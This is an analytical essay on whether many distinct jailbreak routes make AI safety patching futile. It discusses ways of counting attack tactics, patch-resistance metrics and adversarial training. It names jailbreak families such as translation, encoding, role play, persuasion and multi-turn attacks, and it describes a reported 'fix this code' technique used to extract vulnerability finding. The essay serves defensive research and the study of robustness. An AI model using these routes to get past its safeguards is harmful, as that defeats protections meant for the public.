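# Does the number of distinct exploit routes predict resistance to safety patching?

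## The claim and the background it needs

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. People keep finding inputs that get the help anyway, and the companies keep changing their systems to block them. After several years, the list of known ways around safety training is long, and many people conclude from the number of different routes that fixing them one at a time will never be enough. This argument has no canonical author, and the people who make it seldom spell out the steps.

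The claim bears on how companies handle reports of jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Google sees little use in a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They accept that there are many jailbreaks but disagree with Google, arguing that some methods block a whole class of attacks after a few examples.

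### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, which teaches it to continue almost anything, harmful or not. They train it to refuse requests later. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair requests with the responses they want, then adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its computation) to make each token of those responses more probable.

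Refusals are included in this process as ordinary training examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training set in which about 5% of the pairs are refusals is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that use tools, describes a very small training set of 80 harmful requests, paired in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. The harmless requests are meant to keep the model answering questions that only sound dangerous. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a question about how to shoot a person and another about where to shoot a good photo.

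Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). In a variant of supervised fine-tuning, the training examples include written reasoning that justifies the safety decision. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares this variant with two other training methods.

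This kind of training requires a huge variety of inputs to lead to almost the same sentence, as the eight refusals for 80 requests illustrate. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) likens this to fitting an outlier in a data set, and raises the possibility that such behaviour is easy to learn and just as easy to overwrite. The examples also specify what the model should output, but not which feature of a request should trigger it. A model can come to rely on an alarming word, a familiar phrasing or the actual purpose of the request, and all of these may work equally well on the training set.

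A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce an output its safety measures were meant to prevent. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified version of a prompt the model refuses, in order to get an answer to the original. It traces such attacks to two faults in training. First, developers train the same model to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these objectives against each other. Second, general training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

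Some evidence about jailbreaks comes from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute between reading a request and producing the first token of a reply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a simple way to read them. Researchers collect activations from harmful requests that the model refused and from harmless requests, then fit a classifier that tells the two groups apart using a weighted sum of the activations. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the sum measures how far a given case lies along it. Because the groups differ in harmfulness as well as refusal, the classifier may be detecting harmfulness rather than refusal itself. Researchers can use such measurements to investigate whether two jailbreaks that look very different have the same effect inside the model.

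### What a patch changes

A route is a way of reaching a given failure, and a targeted patch is a change a developer makes to stop one known route or a small set of them. Some patches don't change the model itself. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) study five of these in *Rapid Response*, including text filters, a separate classifier that screens incoming prompts, and a protective suffix that the system adds to the user's message. Other patches intervene on the model's activations while it runs.

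Adversarial training changes the model's weights. Developers create attacks, pair them with the responses the model should have given, and train on the pairs. This works the same way as ordinary refusal training and has the same uncertainty. It makes refusal more likely on the attacks in the set, but it doesn't determine how far the change will spread. The model may have learned to recognise one style of attack, or something about harmful requests in general. *Patcher* (2026), which deals with hidden triggers planted in a model during training, warns that repair by fine-tuning typically overfits to the single reported case, suppressing the symptom but leaving the underlying mechanism in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training against diverse attacks a standard but flawed defence.

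### Measuring what a patch leaves behind

Testing a patch on the attack that prompted it reveals little, for the same reason that a pupil's score on questions seen in advance reveals little. What matters is how much of the failure remains on routes that played no part in building the patch. With the attack success rate defined as the share of attempts that produce the failure, the measure is

**resistance ratio = attack success rate after the patch ÷ attack success rate before it, both on held-out routes.**

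A ratio near 0 means the patch stopped nearly everything, including attacks its builders did not use. A ratio of 1 means it had no effect beyond its target, and a ratio above 1 means the other routes work better than before.

A hypothetical model has four known routes to the same failure. Route A succeeds in 60% of attempts, B in 50%, C in 40% and D in 30%. The developer builds a patch using only examples of A, and the success rates fall to 3% for A, 5% for B, 5% for C and 20% for D. Attackers then search for new routes, spending equal effort on the original model and the patched one.

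| Attack | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, source of the patch | 60% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Routes B, C and D, held out (average) | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Adaptive attack, equal effort | 75% | 60% | 0.80 |

The top row alone would suggest a near-complete fix. The held-out average is also encouraging, but it obscures route D, which has a ratio of 0.67 and which any sensible attacker would now choose. The bottom row is discouraging. An adaptive attack is designed or searched for with the defence in place, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence must be tested against such attacks before anyone can call it robust. Held-out routes don't provide that test, because they were found against a model without the patch. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes the equivalent in ordinary software, where a repair stopped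 the original exploit, but the attacker read the repair and a later attack succeeded.

Peng and colleagues report the inverse of the ratio, the factor by which attack success falls, and they separate attacks that use a known strategy from unseen variants of it. An unseen variant is an easier test than a held-out route, because it still belongs to the strategy used to make the patch. Peng and colleagues also exclude strategies that never succeeded against a given model, for which the ratio would be meaningless. Both rates in the ratio must use the same definition of success, and definitions differ between papers. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic answer, whatever its quality, while *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of verified failures for testing repairs, includes only clear and usable harmful assistance.

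A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes a milder form of this, in which developers train a system to recognise the signs of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when the request is benign. The ratio therefore means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests. It can also miss changes in the effort an attack takes. If attackers with unlimited time succeed every time both before and after a patch, the ratio is 1, even if the second break-in took a hundred times as much effort as the first. This could arise in practice, since the *Singapore Consensus* reports that experts can consistently get past the safeguards of leading systems, but that doing so now takes significantly more effort.

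### The claim as an argument

Written out, the claim has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Many routes to a failure mean many separate causes of it.
2. A targeted patch removes one cause.
3. So the work of fixing the failure grows with the number of routes.

The popular version of the claim is that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to block them all, as the blog essay *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)* puts it. An older version comes from theoretical writing on advanced AI. *Patch resistance*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the term to problems where most simple solutions fail and recreate the difficulty somewhere else. The related entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a mechanism. If a system is searching for ways to reach a goal and its designers forbid one, the next best is likely to be very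 similar. With jailbreaks, the attacker does most of the searching instead of the model, but the same mechanism applies.

Arbital's inference applies less well to the claim about exploit routes. Arbital starts from a known source of trouble and predicts that failures will recur. The claim about routes instead infers the source of failures from their number, but a long list of failures could have come from many sources or from one.

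If the claim were right, the work of patching would grow with the number of attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) calculates how fast in a simple case. There are N attacks, testers find one at random in each round, and each repair closes only the attack they found. When k attacks remain open, finding one of them takes N/k rounds on average, so closing all N takes an average of N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) rounds. That is about 72 rounds for 20 attacks and 171 for 40. Doubling the number of attacks more than doubles the work because the last few take so long to find.

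Even so, 171 rounds is a finite number, so the popular conclusion that fixing attacks one by one will *fail* needs further support. Majumdar and Chavan's result assumes that every reported attack gets a working repair and that later updates preserve the earlier repairs. If either assumption is false, patching may never end. They also analyze a set of attacks that keeps growing, as it can when conversations get longer. In that case, developers can eventually close every particular attack while some attack remains open at every moment. Combining techniques could have a similar effect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, and 20 techniques make 190 pairs.

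### The rival reading

Many routes may also lead to one shared weakness. *P2Patch* (2026), a paper on automated repair, starts from the fact that attackers can often reach a single flaw in a program by several paths, so blocking the input that exposed the flaw does not show that the flaw is gone.

For language models, the best-developed candidate for a shared weakness comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. If the reply opens with an apology, a refusal follows, but if anything changes that opening, little prevents a harmful answer. Several seemingly unrelated attacks would then succeed because of what the paper calls "a shared underlying issue". Patching one attack would leave the others working, while training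 that also changed behaviour later in the reply would weaken them all. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the same weakness as a "single-point attack surface".

Majumdar and Chavan's model also covers this case. They group attacks into regions, each of which a single repair can close. If the m regions are equal in size, the same formula applies with m in place of N, so the average number of rounds depends on the number of regions and not on the number of attacks. Twenty attacks take three rounds on average if they are split evenly between two regions, and one round if they are all in the same region.

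In this model, a region is whatever one repair can cover. The number of regions therefore depends on the available repairs as much as on the model under attack, so a developer who has only text filters faces more separate problems than one who can retrain the model. The claim requires independent routes, with no shared step where one fix would close them all, and counting routes does not show that they are independent.

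Both readings start from the same 20 routes, and both predict a held-out ratio close to 1 when a developer patches one of them. Reports of failed patches, however many there are, therefore can't decide between the readings. They disagree about whether a single deeper change could bring the ratio down far across all the routes. No change should do so if the routes have separate causes. If they share a weakness, a change at the right point should, and it should keep working against attackers who know about it.

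A weakness shared by many exploit routes could still be hard to fix. Arbital's patch-resistant problems have a common source, which is what makes them hard. Wei and colleagues trace many jailbreaks to only two faults, but suspect that both are inherent in how developers currently train models. If so, patching would fail as the claim predicts, but because of the training method rather than the number of routes.

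Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument. Whether many routes mean many causes depends partly on how researchers count routes, but they can also check the activations. If attacks that look unrelated produce the same internal change, that is evidence against the premise. Held-out ratios after real patches test the premise that a patch removes one cause. A ratio well below 1 means the patch also weakened routes it didn't target, and a ratio above 1 means that closing one route made another more useful. Failures with only one known route test the conclusion, because if they also resist removal, something besides the number of routes must be responsible. Defences that act where routes meet test the rival reading, that the routes share a weakness. If these defences succeeded under adaptive attack, that would be strong evidence for a shared weakness. Failure would be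 harder to interpret, since it could mean that the routes never met or that nobody has yet found a fix that works where they do.

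## What makes two routes distinct, and how they are counted

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Welsh and in Tamil. Someone listing its jailbreaks could record one route called translation, two routes (one for each language), or a separate route for every translated request that worked, which might give thousands. The model and the work of fixing it are the same however the routes are counted.

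Lists of jailbreaks differ in length partly because people count routes at different levels. The lowest level is the prompt, where any change of wording makes a new route. A tactic is a trick that many prompts can share, such as translating a request or presenting it as fiction. A family is a group of tactics that a taxonomy puts under one heading. An internal mechanism is the change inside the model that turns a refusal into an answer, and tactics from different families may produce the same change.

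The table gives counts at each level for one lightly safety-trained model, Tulu2-7B. The prompt and tactic counts come from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), in which Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched the logs of two public chatbot data sets for prompts that got harmful answers from this model. The family counts come from three taxonomies, on the assumption that each covers all the tactics.

| Level | Two routes are the same if | Routes for Tulu2-7B |
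|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the wording is identical | 16,854 |
| Tactic | descriptions of the trick are similar enough | 5,688 |
| Family | a taxonomy puts them under one heading | 3, 4 or 7 |
| Internal mechanism | they cause the same change inside the model | unknown |

Filling in the bottom row requires measuring activations, and reading prompts is not enough. If Qi and colleagues are right that safety training mostly affects the opening tokens of a reply, a large share of the 5,688 tactics could work through one mechanism. The argument that many routes imply many causes depends on the bottom row, but the long lists people cite come from the rows above it.

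### Prompts and families

The number of possible prompts grows exponentially as more tactics can be combined. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, of which 23 can carry a harmful request on their own and another 21 are optional additions. The additions alone allow 2²¹ combinations, about two million, and multiplying by 23 gives 48 million. Including the remaining building blocks and excluding combinations that make no sense brings the total to over 100 million. One more optional addition would roughly double that total, although it would be only one new idea.

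Exact wordings also go out of date. Timm and colleagues expected public jailbreaks to work poorly if copied word for word, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. In most cases, the researchers therefore wrote a new version of the same trick. Each rewrite is a new route if routes are counted by prompt, but not if they are counted by tactic.

Families have the opposite problem, since there are few of them and the number depends on the taxonomy's purpose. *BELLS-O* (2026) has thirteen techniques in three categories. It evaluates systems that screen prompts, not the models behind them, so it leaves out attacks that a program generates against a particular model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses four families, divided into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) has seven families.

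Persuasion can count as forty routes, thirteen, six, one or part of one, depending on how techniques are selected and grouped. Giarrusso and colleagues start from an earlier study that found forty persuasion techniques and grouped them into thirteen strategies. They reduce the strategies most relevant to jailbreaks to six categories, all within one family. *BELLS-O* combines persuasion and distraction into a single technique.

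The MLCommons and *Guarding the Guardrails* taxonomies both sort attacks by "mechanism", meaning what the attacker does to the prompt rather than a process observed in the model's activations. Seventeen such mechanisms could therefore all work through the same process inside the model.

### How WildTeaming reached 5,700 tactics

Jiang and colleagues first read about 200 of their prompts and defined 35 tactics. They then gave each of the 16,854 prompts to GPT-4, which identified the underlying request and the tactics used to disguise it. When GPT-4 found a tactic not on the list, it wrote a new definition. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, about six per prompt.

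Many of those mentions were duplicates. To remove them, the researchers converted each definition into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then clustered the definitions with a similarity threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters. They compared definitions rather than names because GPT-4 had sometimes given the same trick very different names.

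The clustering therefore measured how alike GPT-4's descriptions were. Two descriptions of the same trick can fall into separate clusters if they emphasise different details, and a lower threshold would have merged more of them. The count also doesn't show that all 5,688 tactics work. Jiang and colleagues knew that each whole prompt had succeeded, but a typical prompt contained six tactics, and some may have contributed nothing. Timm and colleagues tested their own building blocks by comparing random jailbreaks with and without each one, and found that several made almost no difference or lowered the success rate.

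The MLCommons labelling rule would have given a much smaller total from the same prompts. It assigns each attack only to its dominant mechanism, so labels never overlap. This makes it easier to check how much of the taxonomy a test covers, but it doesn't record combinations of mechanisms, which account for much of the growth in routes.

Jiang and colleagues also ran several automated searches against another model, Vicuna-7B, and counted the tactics in the successful attacks. Their own method, which combines tactics from the chat logs, produced 55 clusters. PAIR, in which a language model proposes attacks and revises them, produced 27. AutoDAN, which mutates jailbreaks written by people, produced 36. AutoDAN therefore found more tactics than PAIR, but far fewer distinct prompts. Its successful attacks were almost copies of one another, with an average similarity of 0.97 against 0.53 for PAIR,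 and it could hardly ever find a second attack different enough to count as unique.

### Grouping routes by meaning

Another approach groups attacks by what they leave unchanged. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, start from inputs that mean the same thing but differ in form. A user can write a request in English or Welsh, in one message or several, as text or as an image of text. If a model responds safely to one version, it should respond safely to all of them. The researchers call this strong structural safety generalization.

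Their formal definition uses a pairing, M, that matches each input in one set with an input of the same meaning in another, such as an English request with its Welsh translation. A system is M-link safe if a safe response to either member of a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. All attacks that exploit one pairing count as a single problem, however many prompts it includes. Pairings can also form larger classes, such as translation, which includes English–Welsh and English–Tamil.

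They propose a weaker version for practical research, with four conditions. The inputs must have the same meaning, people must be able to explain the attack, and the attack must work on several models and for many different harmful requests. The first condition excludes attacks that add a competing instruction, because those change what the prompt means. Wei and colleagues identified two training faults. The approach covers much of one, in which safety training fails to reach unfamiliar kinds of text, but leaves out the other.

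To test whether form matters, Broomfield and colleagues wrote 4,136 harmful requests in six versions each, varying the form of the answer requested and the number of messages. On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% when spread over several. These averages are close, but the successes were often on different requests. Of the attacks that worked on the model Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in one. A patch for one form could therefore leave many attacks in the other untouched.

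The grouping is useful if one fix can cover a whole group, and some evidence suggests it can. Broomfield and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite incoming prompts, including any images, as plain English, and blocked a prompt if the model refused the rewritten version. The success rate of the two types of image attack that had worked best on GPT-4o fell from 44% to 6%, while wrongful refusals rose from 13% to 17%. This shows that one fix can work against more than one known attack, but the test didn't include adaptive attacks.

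### Independent routes

Timm and colleagues try to correct for near-duplicates directly. They consider two models with ten working jailbreaks each. On one model all ten are variations of a single technique, while on the other they are ten different techniques, so the second model is more exposed. To express this as a number, they calculate how much any two jailbreaks overlap: the building blocks they share, divided by all the building blocks that either contains, leaving out those common to every jailbreak in the test. For n equally successful jailbreaks with an average overlap of r, their formula reduces to

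**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).**

Ten jailbreaks count as ten if they have no overlap, as 1.8 if their overlap is one half, and as one if they are identical. This correction is still based on the jailbreaks' ingredients rather than their effects inside the model.

A stricter definition of independence comes from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. In a diagram of the possible attacks, the harmful request is at one end, the harmful answer is at the other, and each step an attack can pass through is a node in between. Each route is a path from the request to the answer, and two routes are independent if they share no intermediate node.

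In 1927 the mathematician Karl Menger proved that if no direct link joins the two ends, the largest number of paths that share no intermediate node equals the smallest number of nodes whose removal cuts every path. With three such independent paths, a defender must remove at least three nodes, because each removal breaks at most one of them. Less obviously, if there are no more than three independent paths, a defender can always cut every path by removing three nodes, even if the diagram contains thousands of overlapping paths.

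Suppose that translation, encoding, role play, fiction and flattery all work by stopping the model from registering a request as harmful. The diagram has five paths, one for each tactic, but they all go through that internal step, so the largest set of independent paths has one member. Removing the step closes all five routes, while a developer who blocks tactics instead has to block all five.

Now suppose that translation and encoding keep the model from detecting the harm, while role play, fiction and flattery don't affect detection but weaken the refusal that should follow. Translation and role play no longer share a step, so there are two independent paths and a defender needs two cuts, one at each step. If each of the five tactics could work through either step, there would be ten paths, but the same two cuts would block them all. If every attack had to pass through both steps in turn,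 one cut at either step would be enough.

The theorem applies only if tactics meet in this way, which experiments on a given model's activations would have to test.

Menger's theorem also applies less well when the repair is retraining, because it assumes that removing a node leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. A filter in front of the model comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. Retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for many purposes, so it can weaken several steps slightly, open a new connection, or close a path that nobody was targeting. The minimum cut for the old diagram then no longer applies to the new one. Removing a step may also make the model much less useful, for example if the step depends on understanding translated text.

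### Counts and search effort

The number of known routes depends partly on how hard people have looked for them. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested several leading models with 1,000 jailbreaks that a program assembled at random and 500 that an experienced tester assembled from the same building blocks. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of harmful requests in one or more of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

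| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

With expert help and no change to the models, the share of attempts that produced a universal jailbreak rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was attacking the same weak points more effectively, because the two methods' success rates were closely correlated across models and areas (0.93). The correlation shows that the same models were weak in the same areas under both methods, but not that the jailbreaks had the same internal cause.

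Finding no successes in a random sample is good evidence that working combinations are rare, but there could still be many of them. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the usual 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3 in 1,000. With 100 million possible combinations, that allows for up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

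*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of harmful assistance from AI agents, avoids the problem by reporting the effort needed to cause a failure instead of the total number of routes. It estimates the share of harmful scenarios in which a system still hasn't failed after a given number of attack strategies. If a system withstands every strategy, the method records only that a first failure would take more strategies than were tested.

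### Estimating the routes nobody has found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they trap butterflies and want to estimate how many species they have missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how Böhme applied ecologists' methods to software, treating test inputs as butterflies and kinds of program behaviour as species. The same methods can be used to estimate how many jailbreak tactics have been missed.

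The useful information is in the rare finds. If a collector has caught almost every species many times, few are likely to be missing. If many species have turned up just once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, and the number seen exactly twice, f₂:

**estimated total = kinds observed + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂).**

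Suppose testers have seen 40 tactics, 20 of them once and 8 twice. The estimated total is 40 + 400 ÷ 16 = 65, so at least 25 tactics remain unseen. This estimate is a lower bound because very rare tactics hardly ever appear in a sample.

The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly f₁, the number of kinds seen only once, divided by the number of observations. If the 40 tactics came from 200 successful attacks, the chance is 20 in 200, or 10%. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a standard method for forecasting how many new kinds will appear in an extra sample performs well until that sample is as large as the original, and can become unstable after that.

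The estimate depends on how the analyst separates one tactic from another. If the analyst decides that the 20 tactics seen once are 10 tactics seen twice each, the number of observed tactics drops to 30 and f₁ drops to zero. The same attacks now give an estimate of 30, less than half the original figure.

Chao1 also assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed set of kinds, and that the chance of seeing each kind stays the same. Attackers break all of these conditions. They copy each other's successes, so one forum post can make a tactic appear hundreds of times. Some deliberately look for new tactics, which adds tactics seen only once. Attackers also drop tactics that companies have patched and invent others, so the set changes. Copying can make the estimate too low and novelty-seeking can make it too high, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. A random test like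 that of Timm and colleagues comes closer to meeting the assumptions, but it can only draw on the 67 building blocks its designers already knew.

### Routes per failure and failures per route

Besides counting the routes to a given failure, one can count the failures that a single route leads to, and published totals sometimes mix the two. MLCommons keeps them separate by classifying attacks and hazards independently, so testers can pair any attack with any hazard. Version 1.0 of its benchmark has twelve attacks and eleven hazards, which makes 132 possible combinations.

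Suppose a model fails in eleven of those squares. The failures could come from one attack that works for every hazard, or from eleven attacks that all work for the same hazard. In the first case, a single patch could fix all eleven failures. In the second, the developer may need between one and eleven patches, depending on whether the attacks share a step.

Expert attempts produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the four other areas Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. A total across all areas would have hidden the improvement in biology. Timm and colleagues also found that the expert's jailbreaks were more likely than the random ones to work in three or more areas, so the expert had increased both the number of routes and the number of failures per route.

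The claim about patching is about how many routes lead to the same failure, because an attacker who wants one kind of help needs only a route to that. The number of failures a single route can cause affects how much damage a jailbreak can do and how urgently a company should patch it.

### Precedents in computer security

Security engineers have long used counts like these. A program's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can send data in or get data out, such as network connections and input forms. Reducing it makes sense because nobody can attack through an entry point that no longer exists. But its size doesn't measure how secure the code behind each entry point is, and one badly written form can be more dangerous than fifty good ones. The measure works especially poorly for chatbots. Timm and colleagues list only five parts of a model's input that an attacker can manipulate,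 but these allow more than 100 million combinations of tactics.

Counting the paths through a network is closer to counting jailbreaks. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) works through an example with three attack paths to a target computer and treats a higher number of paths as lower security. Menger's theorem shows that this can be misleading, because repairing one vulnerable machine blocks all three paths if they all run through it, whereas blocking two paths that share no vulnerable machine takes two repairs.

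These path counts also include only vulnerabilities that someone has found. For the others, engineers can count zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the defenders don't yet know about. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) reports that these attacks exploited 9 vulnerabilities in 2008, 12 in 2009 and 14 in 2011. It also notes that researchers had yet to study a more important quantity, how susceptible a given computer is to such attacks. Similarly, a list of past jailbreaks doesn't measure how susceptible a model is to jailbreaks no one has found yet.

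A measure called k-zero-day safety is meant to fill that gap. Its value, k, is the smallest number of different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a target, so a higher k means a safer system. A chatbot with an input filter, a trained refusal and an output filter would have a k of 3 if an attacker needed a separate trick for each. Because k measures the length of the easiest route, a system with a hundred routes that each need three tricks scores better than a system with one route that needs only one. The measure's weakness is that it treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find and assumes that flaws in different components are separate. If one trick gets past both filters and the refusal, k is 1, and adding another filter that the same trick gets past won't raise it.

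## What patches against known attacks fix

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a new classifier to stop one reported jailbreak. The patch is unusually well documented in public because the jailbreak had already led to the affected model's withdrawal.

### A patch for one reported technique

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A second model, Mythos 5, has the same network but fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of cyberattack abilities. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export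 controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Fable refused to review code for security flaws but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate weak points. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that in one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

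Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. The US Commerce Department then lifted the export controls, and users began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The 99% figure applies only to the attack that prompted the patch, not to held-out routes. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in July and found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic knew of none before the patch either, so their result can't show what the patch added.

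Anthropic reports that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach anything dangerous. A wider safety margin can stop attacks that nobody has reported yet, but it also blocks more ordinary work. Developers can later loosen a classifier to allow some of that work. In a separate case, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable's biology classifier and retrained it to allow more benign uses.

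In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, which he described as easy to resolve, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

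张 reports in *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, on a Chinese financial news site, that the National Security Agency had concluded that users could get past Fable's safeguards. Government agencies did not have the staff to track every possible jailbreak of every model, so officials wanted Anthropic to go beyond a single repair, keep looking for jailbreaks and report what it found.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, wrote that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Kahn reports that she was one of about 100 security professionals who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls. They argued that other models, including some that anyone can download, could review code in much the same way. Anthropic's own tests supported this, since several weaker models found the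 same flaws.

Sacks was right that Anthropic could close the reported route quickly, as it took less than three weeks. Moussouris was too pessimistic about blocking it but largely right about the side effects, because the extra false alarms affected the kind of work she wanted to protect. Neither prediction shows what would happen with the next technique. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It aims instead to make finding them require a lot of resources, and to discover the serious ones before attackers do.

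### Severity and the number of routes

The dispute over Fable was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to judge that. Anthropic has since published a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks on four criteria. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | it takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
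| Breadth | the same technique works for more tasks or targets |
| Ease of weaponisation | turning it into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

Assessors add up the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before any other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. The Amazon technique would also score at or near zero if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things.

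Breadth counts the tasks that one technique unlocks, so it doesn't measure the number of routes to a failure. If a hundred techniques all work only for the same narrow task, each gets a low score, even though a developer might need a hundred patches to stop them.

The draft treats difficulty of repair as a reason to adjust the score, not one of its components. Assessors can raise the level if a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model that will take a long time to patch, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other unpatched jailbreaks. A mild jailbreak could therefore still be very hard to remove.

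### When the failure is perfectly defined

Repairing code is useful to both defenders and attackers, so nobody could define exactly which output Fable was supposed to withhold. Perhaps patches fail only because developers can't define the failure precisely. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested existing defences on a task with a precise definition of failure, which was any output containing the word "purple".

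Fine-tuning the model and processing its input still didn't reliably stop attackers from eliciting the word. Because the definition was exact here, vague definitions of harm can't fully explain why attacks succeed.

A simple program solves the purple problem by searching every reply for the word and withholding any reply that contains it. An unlimited number of prompts might lead a model to write "purple", but every route has to end in an output containing the word. In terms of Menger's theorem, the program removes a node that every path goes through, so the number of paths doesn't matter.

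The purple problem shows that a failure can have endless routes and still be easy to stop if the repair is in the right place, which here is the model's output. It doesn't show that output filters will work for weapons or cyberattacks, because nobody has a test for real harms that is as exact as a word search. A classifier has to judge what the outputs mean, and an attacker can look for harmful ones that it misjudges.

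### The objective of adversarial training

Fine-tuning a model against attacks works less directly than searching for a word. In its full form, adversarial training has this objective:

**choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over requests x, of [the maximum, over attacks a in A, of loss(θ, a(x))].**

Here x is a harmful request, A is the set of attacks included in training, and a(x) is the request disguised by attack a. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the desired response, which is a refusal. Researchers call this a min-max objective because it contains a maximisation inside a minimisation.

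Training alternates between two steps. For each request, a search looks for the disguise that works best against the current model (the inner maximum). The training program then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to refuse that disguised request. A different disguise may now work best, so the search starts again.

Suppose a request has three disguises, which the model refuses 90%, 20% and 60% of the time. The search selects the second, and training raises its refusal rate to 95%. The model now refuses the third disguise least often, so the next round trains on that one. Training on all three equally would also put effort into the first disguise, which worked only 10% of the time. As in ordinary refusal training, developers also mix in harmless requests paired with normal answers.

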